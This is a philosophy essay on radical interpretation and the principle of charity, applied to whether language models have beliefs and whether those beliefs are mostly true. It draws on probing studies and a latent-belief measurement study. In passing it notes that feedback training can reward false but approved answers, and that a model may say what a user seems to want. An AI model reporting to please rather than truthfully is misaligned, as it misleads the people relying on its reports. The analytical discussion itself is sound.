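# Can Interpreting an AI System's Statements Show That Its Beliefs Are About the World and Mostly True?

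## How can a speaker's statements show what it believes?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time, with no prior knowledge of either. Two American philosophers, W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, developed the idea from 1960 onwards as a thought experiment about human language. If an interpreter can understand a stranger by watching and listening, the assumptions she has to make about the stranger are a clue to what having beliefs involves. Davidson thought that she has to assume the stranger is mostly right about the world. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the attempt to work out an AI system's beliefs and goals as closely related to radical interpretation. If Davidson's conclusion also applies to AI systems, then interpreting a model's statements in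 the right way would show that the model has mostly true beliefs about real things.

### One report, four questions

Suppose a woman tells a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that she has put a key in a box and a letter in a drawer. She asks where the key is, and the model produces the sentence "The key is in the box." That sentence is a report, a statement that appears to say how things are.

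The model's report may not express a belief. A toy with a voice chip could play the same words, and nobody would think the toy had a belief about keys. Even if the model does have a belief, we can still ask what its words refer to. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing or kind it is about. "The key" might refer to the brass object in the room, or only to the woman's notes.

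A belief's content, the claim believed, determines the conditions under which the belief is true. If the woman's brother has since moved the key to the drawer, the belief that it is in the box is false, even if it is sensible. A state tracks a fact when it would change if the fact changed, by a route that does not depend on luck. A model that answers "in the box" to every question about keys, because keys in stories tend to be in boxes, is right when the key is in the box, but its answer does not track the key's location. The model in the example tracks the location only through what the woman types, so its report would change if she moved the key and mentioned it, but not if she moved the key and forgot to mention it.

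Such a model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths are set by training. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of human writing. People then compare or score the model's answers, and further training on this feedback makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Neither stage involves this brass key, and the feedback rewards answers that people approve of. People usually approve of true answers, but they sometimes approve of false ones too.

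When the network processes the woman's notes, it produces a pattern of numerical activity that researchers with access to the network can record. Such a pattern counts as an internal representation if it stands for something and the model uses it that way. Researchers look for representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from the activity. They can follow up with an intervention, changing the activity to see how the output changes. Chalmers describes an experiment that closely resembles the key case. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) studied a network that processed text about a miniature world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest." They trained probes to read from the network's activity whether the chest contained the key, with some success. Chalmers considers the result only suggestive, because activity can correlate with a fact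 without representing it.

### Why belief and meaning have to come together

A model tells a woman that the key is in the box, but she finds the box empty because the key is in the drawer. If she considers only what the model says and not its internals, two explanations fit. The more obvious one is that the model has a false belief about the key. The other is that it uses "box" for what she calls a drawer and has a true belief. She could work out the belief if she knew what the model meant by "box", or the meaning if she knew the belief, but she can't determine both from this one statement.

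Davidson called a speaker's acceptance of a sentence a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* explains that a speaker who believes that p, and believes that her sentence s expresses that p, will infer that s is true. An outsider who knows only that she accepts s can therefore assign it a different meaning and still explain her acceptance by attributing a different belief to her. This is why Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) claims that a theory for interpreting a speaker must assign meanings and specify beliefs simultaneously. The outsider's evidence cannot include a detailed account of the speaker's beliefs, since those are part of what the outsider is trying to find out.

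People rarely notice this problem in ordinary conversation, because those who share a language take the meanings of words as given and infer beliefs from what is said. A radical interpreter cannot take the meanings as given, even when a language model writes fluent English. The words have settled meanings for the people who read them, but part of her task is to find out whether they have those meanings for the model.

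### From radical translation to radical interpretation

Quine described the older version of this exercise, radical translation, in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would say herself, and then tests it. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points at another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker answers "Evet." She asks the same question about an owl, and the speaker answers "York."

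Quine allows the linguist only one kind of evidence, which is the speaker's assent to or dissent from sentences under given sensory stimulation. If the same stimulations prompt the speaker to assent to "Gavagai" and the linguist to assent to "Lo, a rabbit", the sentences have the same "stimulus meaning" and she may pair them as translations. She begins with what Quine called observation sentences, whose truth varies with the scene and on which nearly everyone in the community would agree on the spot.

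Davidson wanted more than a manual that pairs sentences with sentences, because someone can translate one language into another without understanding either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* points out. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson asked what knowledge would enable someone to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without already taking meaning for granted.

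Davidson's answer about the knowledge is a theory of truth for the speaker's language. The theory has to yield, for every sentence s the speaker could use, a theorem of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p is a sentence the interpreter uses to describe the world. For Portuguese, one theorem would be:

"A neve é branca" is true if and only if snow is white.

No one can learn infinitely many theorems one at a time, so the theory derives them from a finite set of axioms about words. For example, one axiom is that "a neve" refers to snow, and another is that "é branca" is true of white things. A rule for combining them gives the theorem for "A neve é branca". Davidson took this kind of theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who assumed that the interpreter knows which sentences translate which and used this to define truth. Davidson instead assumed a grasp of truth and hoped to use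 it to explain meaning.

A theorem can be true and still give the wrong meaning. "A neve é branca" is true, and grass is green, so it is correct that "A neve é branca" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replies that theorems cannot be judged one at a time. A theory with this result would probably have to connect "neve" with grass, and the mistake would show as soon as the speaker pointed at a snowdrift and said "neve". The theorems must also hold as laws, so that they support claims about what would have been the case. If snow had been blue, the Portuguese sentence would have been false, whatever colour grass was.

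Davidson allowed the interpreter more evidence than Quine did. She may start from the fact that a speaker holds a sentence true, which she can notice before she knows what the sentence means. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, concede that holding a sentence true is already an attitude to do with meaning. But knowing only that someone accepts a sentence does not reveal which belief lies behind it. With a language model, it is uncertain even whether the model holds the sentence true. A model can produce "The key is in the box" as a line in a story, or because the user seemed to want to hear it, and the words will look the same as if it held the sentence true.

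Davidson also moved the relevant causes outward. Where Quine spoke of stimulation at the sense organs, Davidson spoke of rabbits.

### A speaker who says "lá se vai um gato"

Imagine an interpreter who knows no Portuguese and spends a few weeks with a man in Recife, in Brazil. One morning a cat crosses the yard and he remarks, "Lá se vai um gato." (It means "there goes a cat", but she does not know that.) Her procedure can follow the steps that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lays out for "Gavagai". She begins with a note of one occasion:

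At nine on Monday, the speaker holds "lá se vai um gato" true, and a cat is passing within his view.

She collects more cases. When he is silent she tries the sentence on him as a question and watches whether he agrees. He agrees for cats, and refuses for dogs and buses. So she generalises:

The speaker holds "lá se vai um gato" true exactly when a cat is passing in view of him.

And from there she moves to a theorem of the kind Davidson wanted:

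When the speaker says "Lá se vai um gato", the sentence is true if and only if a cat is passing him at that time.

In the last step, the interpreter moves from a generalisation about the speaker's attitude to a theorem about truth. She can do this only by assuming that when he thinks something is passing, it usually is. If he systematically mistook cats for small dogs, the same observations would fit a sentence meaning "there goes a small dog".

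Davidson held that the simplest sentences are about whatever usually causes speakers to hold them true. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, quotes a late remark in which he claims to have insisted for some thirty years that this must be so for people's earliest sentences. On this view, the man's sentence is about cats because cats prompt it. That still leaves a choice of causes, since every time a cat passes there is also a cat-shaped patch of light on the man's retina. Davidson later appealed to triangulation, in which two creatures respond to one object and to each other's responses, to explain why the cat is the cause that determines what the sentence is about.

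The theorem so far treats the sentence as a single unit. But the man also says "lá se vai o ônibus" as a bus pulls away, and "o gato está dormindo" beside a sleeping cat. The interpreter can now guess that "gato" goes with cats and "lá se vai" with departures, and she can begin to use her theory to predict sentences she has not yet heard.

Some of the man's statements don't fit her translation. One evening he says his sentence as an opossum moves along the wall. She could widen "gato" to cover opossums, or keep her translation and assume he misidentified the animal in poor light. She waits for more evidence, and the next day he sees an opossum clearly and calls it "um gambá", so she treats the evening's statement as a mistake. A week later, in full sun, he grins and says "lá se vai um gato" as a handsome man walks by, with no animal in sight. Poor light can't explain this, and a belief that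 the passer-by is a cat would conflict with nearly everything else she has attributed to him about cats and men. She does better to give "gato" a second meaning, which is correct because the word is also Brazilian slang for a good-looking man.

In both cases, the speaker held a sentence true when there was no cat. The interpreter attributed the opossum case to a false belief and the handsome man case to what the words meant, choosing each explanation by how well it fit with everything else the speaker said and did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar back-and-forth, in which the interpreter uses provisional meanings to assign provisional beliefs, then adjusts both in light of new behaviour until they reach some sort of equilibrium.

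### What charity asks for

The interpreter assumed, without proving it, that the man was generally right about cats. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must read a speaker as largely consistent and largely right, but they have meant different things by it.

Neil L. Wilson, who coined the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959, meant it as a rule for interpreting proper names. Suppose a man called Charles makes exactly five statements using the name "Caesar". He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule for deciding whom Charles is talking about is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of the statements true. Boadicea's actual husband, Prasutagus, fits only the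 last. Julius Caesar fits the first three and arguably the fourth, so "Caesar" refers to him, and Charles is wrong about the marriage. An interpreter can identify this false belief only because Charles's true statements establish whom he means.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, argues that Wilson meant this as an account of what makes a name refer, whereas Quine turned it into a maxim that translators should suspect any translation that makes people come out silly. Jackman also generalises the rule, arguing that it should apply to all the words of a language at once and give more weight to the commitments a speaker would be slowest to abandon. If someone feels drops from an air conditioner and says "It's raining," a simple count of truths would favour stretching "rain" to cover the drops. A weighted count over the whole language need not, because the speaker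 is presumably far more attached to the idea that rain falls from clouds than to this one remark.

Davidson's version has two parts, which he came to call coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the speaker's attitudes to fit together. To believe that a key is in a box, a speaker must have many other beliefs about keys and boxes, and must take the key's being in the box to rule out its being in the drawer. If a model reports that the key is in the box, then that it is in the drawer, then that it is in both, with no change in the notes, an interpreter soon has no reason to attribute one belief about the key over another. But people also reason badly, and many college students fail a well-known card puzzle about "if ... then" statements. Ludwig replies that psychologists can recognise this as a failure only because they already take the students to understand the task and to respond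 to it more or less reasonably.

Correspondence requires the speaker to be right about the surroundings. Ludwig finds three formulations of it in Davidson: that speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs, especially those prompted by the environment, are mostly true. Ludwig thinks only the last works. If the man in Recife has mostly true beliefs about what is in front of him, then a belief that comes and goes with passing cats is probably about passing cats, and the interpreter has fixed one of her two unknowns. Other readers take Davidson to have wanted something looser. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on indeterminacy, the interpreter should make what the speaker does as intelligible as possible, even when that means attributing a false belief rather than a true one.

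In 1973 Richard Grandy made a similar point with the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter attributes to a speaker the attitudes she supposes she would have had in the speaker's circumstances. In the earlier example of the brother who moved the key, a friend who saw it go into the box and left before it was moved will say "The key is in the box." An interpreter who insisted on making this one sentence true would have to take "box" to mean drawer. Grandy's interpreter instead attributes to the friend a false belief that anyone who left at that point would have had.

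In a case this simple, a sensible follower of Wilson or Davidson would agree with Grandy, because the friend uses "box" correctly everywhere else. Their principles give different results when the speaker's evidence is consistently bad. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, a good interpreter should attribute to someone raised on a thoroughly misleading encyclopedia many false beliefs about its subjects. Language models learn from text of very mixed quality, so if Grandy's principle is the correct one, it does not by itself ensure that a model's beliefs are mostly true. The principle is also hard to apply to models, because no human has learned about the world only by reading billions of pages and having strangers grade the answers, and we can only guess what one would believe in those circumstances.

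### Lewis and the physical facts

Davidson's interpreter observes the speaker from outside, but the American philosopher David Lewis posed the problem differently. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how each of these things depends on the others. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means, none of which we know at the start.

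Lewis did not suppose that anyone could do this. He used the all-knowing investigator only to dramatise his question, which was how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind and language. He answered that a correct interpretation has to fit, at least roughly, widely accepted ideas about how persons work, and he put forward six of these ideas as constraints.

| Constraint | What it asks of an interpretation of Karl |
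|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does; ideally, his action has the highest expected utility of those open to him |
| Truthfulness | He tries to speak truly in his language, and expects the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences |
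| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires come out the same in his language as in the interpreter's |

Lewis's principle of charity is closer to Grandy's than to Wilson's. It holds that a single method of learning from experience should lead both the interpreter and Karl, the person being interpreted, from their own evidence to roughly their own beliefs. The interpreter therefore attributes errors to Karl where his history makes them understandable. Lewis preferred this to a cruder version that would give Karl the interpreter's beliefs wherever possible.

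Davidson's problem is to work out both what Karl's sentences mean and what he believes, given the sentences he accepts. Lewis treats this as one part of this larger problem, and doubts that it has a definite solution on its own. He thinks Davidson's approach relies too heavily on speech as evidence of belief, and neglects other behaviour and the social side of language. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does and everything that has reached his senses, and then work out what his sentences mean. This method has little evidence to use when a chatbot only writes, and rather more when an AI agent opens files, runs programs and buys things.

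The difference between Davidson's and Lewis's versions of interpretation has practical importance for AI systems. Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour, which is a little too strict because Davidson also lets the interpreter use evidence about which sentences the speaker holds true. Chalmers notes that Lewis's version leaves room for evidence about internal mechanisms. Nobody has a full description of a person's brain, but developers have something close to one for a neural network, including its weights, activity, inputs and outputs. Chalmers therefore proposes a computational version of the problem, which is to work out a system's beliefs and goals from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment.

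In one of his examples, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and found by probing that its activity encoded the state of the board. When researchers changed that activity to represent a white tile on a square that had held a black one, the network made moves that fit a white tile there. An interpreter who saw only the unaltered network's moves could not have run this test.

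Still, a complete record of a network's activity consists of numbers, and the interpreter needs some principle that links them to beliefs. Lewis assumed the interpreter had all the physical facts, and he still listed charity among the constraints. He also came to think that he had considered Karl, the person being interpreted, too much in isolation. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) grants that his statement of the problem would have been right only if Karl were a unique being rather than a member of a kind. It is not obvious whether a language model belongs to a kind with other models or with the people whose writing it learned from.

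### From charity to mostly true beliefs

Everything so far concerns how to interpret a speaker. A conclusion about what the speaker's beliefs are like also requires a claim about belief itself. Interpretationism supplies this claim by holding that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. On this view, there are no hidden facts about belief that a correct interpretation could miss, and the conditions for interpreting someone are also conditions for having beliefs.

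Davidson also argued that speakers are interpretable, because language exists for communication and its meanings must therefore be open to public view. Ludwig objects that this may show that creatures who already share a good deal could understand one another, but it does not show that any possible interpreter could understand any speaker in any circumstances. Ludwig thinks Davidson's defence of correspondence depends on the stronger claim.

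If both interpretationism and charity hold, the condition of massive error, in which most of one's beliefs about one's surroundings are false, looks impossible. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* cites Davidson's own phrase for the conclusion, that belief is "in its nature veridical". Applied to AI systems, the argument runs:

1. Believers are interpretable, and whatever an interpreter could correctly interpret as having beliefs does have them.
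2. Interpretation requires charity. Without it, an interpreter cannot separate what a speaker believes from what the speaker's words mean.
3. A charitable interpretation finds most of the speaker's beliefs true, and finds the basic ones to be about the things that usually cause them.
4. So an AI system that an interpreter could correctly interpret has mostly true beliefs about the world.

Even a sound version of this argument would show only that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Any particular report could still be false, so the argument would not tell the woman whether to look in the box or the drawer. The third premise is also about what an interpreter "finds", and she can check a speaker's beliefs only against what she herself takes to be true, whereas the conclusion is about what is true.

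## Is a language model a believer if its behaviour can be read that way?

The argument from charity to mostly true beliefs assumes that anything an interpreter could correctly interpret as having beliefs does have them. Someone can reject this assumption and still accept the principle of charity as a method for finding out what a speaker believes, because a speaker's beliefs might not depend on how anyone would interpret her. Interpretationism holds that they do depend on this, so a speaker cannot secretly lack a belief that a good interpreter would attribute to her. Popularity works the same way. A song is popular because many people like it, so a song that everyone likes cannot secretly be unpopular.

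Someone who accepts charity only as a method of interpretation can make sense of everything a chatbot writes and still wonder whether it believes any of it. For an interpretationist, making sense of the chatbot's writing in the right way would settle whether it has beliefs.

### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Davidson wrote in 1986 that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is "all there is to learn". In *Interpretivism*, Byrne takes this as a plain statement of interpretationism and finds the same view in Daniel Dennett's work.

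Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A player can work from its circuits (the physical stance) or from what its engineers designed it to do (the design stance), but both are hopeless in practice because the machine is too complicated. The player does better with the intentional stance, which treats the computer as an opponent that wants to win and has beliefs about the board. By 1979 Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance is a true believer, and that its beliefs are the ones attributed to it by the most predictive interpretation.

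Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretationist, since Lewis used the all-knowing investigator only to pose his question about Karl. A follower of Lewis can therefore use charity as a constraint on what Karl believes without thinking that Karl's beliefs depend on anyone's judgement about him.

### Beliefs that an interpreter would miss

Byrne states interpretationism as a formula:

x believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.

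The interpreter cannot start out knowing what x believes, or the formula would be trivial. The formula also leaves open which of its two sides explains the other. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the philosopher William Child with separating two versions of the view. On the constitutive version, having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. On the weaker version, the two always go together, and this is enough for the argument about AI systems.

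Byrne thinks that even the weaker version fails. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in tall grass. You believe for a moment that there is a rabbit ahead, but you give no sign of it and soon forget. An interpreter with film of the whole walk would miss the belief. To find it, she would have to know what you would have said if you had met a rabbit hunter just afterwards, and she could not learn that from watching the actual walk.

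Language models are easier subjects in this respect, because an interpreter can run the same model again from the same point in a conversation and ask the rabbit hunter's question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asking a model about the same case many times in fresh conversations. But the question may cause the model to work out an answer that no earlier state contained. The interpreter would then have learned what the model would say, without showing that it already had the belief.

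An interpretationist could defend only half of the formula, that a subject has every belief the ideal interpreter would attribute, though the interpreter may miss some. The argument about AI systems needs only this half. Byrne replies with the example of a man who looks at a cup in good light, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. Any interpreter would say he believes there is a cup. But he may think the cup is an illusion meant to trick him, and be pretending to fall for it. To rule this out, the interpreter again needs to know what he would do in other circumstances. Byrne doubts that an observer could ever know enough, but the objection suggests that good evidence would come from many different situations, arranged so that a real belief and a pretended one lead to different behaviour.

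### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room falls to 18. Anyone can predict this by supposing that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. Child uses the term "pure" interpretationism for the view that anything that can be interpreted as having beliefs has them, which seems to make the thermostat a believer. On "supplemented" interpretationism, being interpretable in this way is enough only if some background condition also holds.

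According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, one such condition comes from Dennett, who requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The thermostat fails this test (their own example is a thermometer). The rule "it closes a circuit when the temperature drops below the setting" is as easy to use as a belief attribution, and it also helps predict what happens when a wire comes loose.

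Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare explanations by their accuracy, their power (whether they yield predictions in a wide range of circumstances) and their tractability (how easy those predictions are to derive). "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but has no power, since we can tell that an apple wants to fall only by seeing it fall. They apply the same reasoning to ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked from stored patterns. Even if ELIZA convinced someone for an hour that it had beliefs, we could predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table, so interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs.

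Other supplements concern what is inside the system. Byrne discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer contains an enormous list of what a typical person would do after any history and stimulation, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke denies that it has beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable, but notes that an interpretationist could agree with Peacocke by letting the ideal interpreter know about such internal facts.

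### What representationalists want in addition

The main rival view, representationalism, holds that whether a system has beliefs depends mainly on facts about its internal states. Its best-known defenders include Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the view as requiring a believer to have an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause behaviour, and plays the role of a belief in the system. The Martian list would probably fail this test because it stores a separate response for each history and has no single state that represents where the key is and influences everything the body does about keys.

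For a representationalist, the way a model answers can be evidence of a belief, but having the belief always takes more than answering that way. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think the representationalist's question about models is the easier one to answer, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals, while the behavioural evidence is more limited than it is for people.

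Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers could recognise a belief by looking at internal activity. Their example is acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Both attitudes can influence what she does, and both have to fit with other things she takes to be true. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To distinguish them, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to make this distinction. If they are right, a representationalist needs careful experiments on behaviour almost as much as an interpretationist does.

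### The case for believing models

Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and then asking it to list features of Lu. It might answer that Lu is human, does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would cite the training text and the model's weights, but nobody could use it to work out the next answer. Anyone can predict much of the same behaviour by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Even if the model invents a detail, such as that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter can use it to predict that the model will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

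If the model's answers about Lu contradicted each other badly enough, the belief would no longer explain them. If its answers on every subject were that inconsistent, interpretationists would say it had no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald present all this as what an interpretationist may conclude, without endorsing interpretationism outright. They support the case with a separate argument from new names that models invent.

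Tractability is the weakest of Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria, because it depends on which rival explanations people have found. It seems to imply that a model could lose its beliefs because someone discovered a simple mechanism behind its answers. They reply that neuroscience has not deprived humans of their beliefs, and that the methods for studying a model's internals are about as unwieldy as those of neuroscience. This is a good reply for a model as a whole, but researchers may well find a short mechanical rule behind one narrow kind of answer. That rule would then explain those answers better than beliefs would, just as ELIZA's rules better explain its answers.

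The interpretationist's case is stronger when a model does more than answer questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording the agent's observations, goals and plans. Joon Park and colleagues (2023) put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one of them the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they wanted, and changed its plans in response. It would be hard to say what connected these conversations without mentioning the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable version of interpretationism implies that such agents have beliefs and desires.

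Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious and consider the question open. They grant that it is natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the state of a program and intending to fix it. But the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and by default each session starts afresh, so it builds up no lasting set of beliefs. Its behaviour also reflects several influences, including its training text, later feedback and the current prompt, and these may not produce one coherent set of desires.

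Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), give a definition that researchers can test. On their version of interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The difficulty is deciding how well the hypothesis must predict those actions.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), without starting from a theory of belief, that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Friedman and Duede add that, for desire, Cappelen and Dever use a list of typical features, such as acting to bring something about, taking pleasure in it, and paying attention to information about it. A system needs enough of these features but not all of them, so a model that felt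 no pleasure could still have desires.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), avoids the dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not the system really has it. Chalmers argues that the language models people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that ELIZA could then be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

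The word "quasi-belief" is still useful for the argument about charity. If we replace "belief" with "quasi-belief" throughout, the first premise becomes true by definition for models, and the conclusion would be that a model's quasi-beliefs are mostly true. That would matter to anyone who relies on a model's reports, even if the model had no mind. But the other premises would still need a defence.

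### The sceptics' reasons

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that these systems seem more human to us as they get better at mimicking human language, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage us to see them as more human than they are. If he is right, an interpreter would be a poor judge of whether a model has beliefs, because human-sounding text makes her attribute them too easily. Interpretationists can partly accept this, since they also think people would be wrong to attribute beliefs to ELIZA. On their view, whether a system has beliefs depends on whether attributing them really is a good explanation of its behaviour, and an interpreter can be wrong about that.

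Other sceptics argue that language models' humanlike behaviour breaks down too easily to support the claim that they have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the robustness strategy. Shanahan and others have pointed out that slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a model says the key is in the box when asked one way and in the drawer when asked another, there may be no single belief that explains both answers.

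Grace Helton argues that a creature has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to strong evidence against it. This raises another doubt about language models, because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adapt to corrections and examples within a conversation, even if they forget them afterwards, and that people forget things too. The woman's model, for instance, could stop reporting that the key is in the box as soon as she typed that her brother had moved it.

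### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to measure how serious the instability is. They reason that if a model has something like a degree of belief about a case, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that case. No single number will predict the answers well if they depend mostly on how the questions are worded.

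Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case, shown here for kidney disease.

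| Kind of question | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | State the probability of disease as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Five-step scale | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose one of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
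| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Decide when a missed case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and otherwise loses 1 |

The last three rows present the same four decisions in different words. If the probability of disease is p, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 has an expected value of rp − (1 − p). This is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1), so for r = 2 someone who maximises expected points should accept the bet when p is above 33.3%. A model that states a probability of 60% and declines this bet is inconsistent, unless it is averse to risk.

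The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where Pr(yes | z) is the probability of a "yes" given z, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). They fit α and β separately for each question and require β to be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose that for the plain screening question α is 2.2 and β is 2. The model would then recommend screening about 10% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25, and about 90% of the time when z is 0.5. The stated probability follows a different rule, under which it scatters around z itself. This ties z to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

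Smolin and Wilder fitted these quantities on one set of cases and tested them on others. In the main test they inferred z for a new case from the three probability answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which measures how often they put cases in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and performance broadly rose with general capability. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the results.

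A harder test asked whether z could predict answers to a type of question that the fitting had left out. Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the threshold, cost and betting questions, and entered the threshold τ that each question implied:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this on two of the three types and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. Predictions stayed very accurate for the best models but got considerably worse for weaker ones. Davidson's interpreter does something similar when she uses her theory to predict sentences she has not yet heard.

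Asking for a probability is apparently enough to find out what the best models believe, without asking all 16 questions. For these models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring z from all the other answers. The stated probability was a significantly worse summary for weak models. Weaker models also applied different thresholds to equivalent questions, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. The strongest models mostly didn't show these framing effects.

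The results weaken the instability objection considerably, at least for strong models making one-off judgements about a yes-or-no fact. They do not settle whether the models are believers. One number would also perfectly predict the answers of a hospital spreadsheet that added up risk points and compared the total with a threshold, but few people would say the spreadsheet believes anything about its patients. A supplemented interpretationist can exclude the spreadsheet, like the thermostat, because its formula explains its answers better than beliefs do. Nobody has such a formula for a model that can judge kidney patients, werewolves and survey experiments from ordinary text. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that these are beliefs.

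### When statements and decisions come apart

Yamin and colleagues used a stricter test. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for each of a hundred patients, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out. This should not happen if the model is a fairly rational agent and its stated probability is its real belief.

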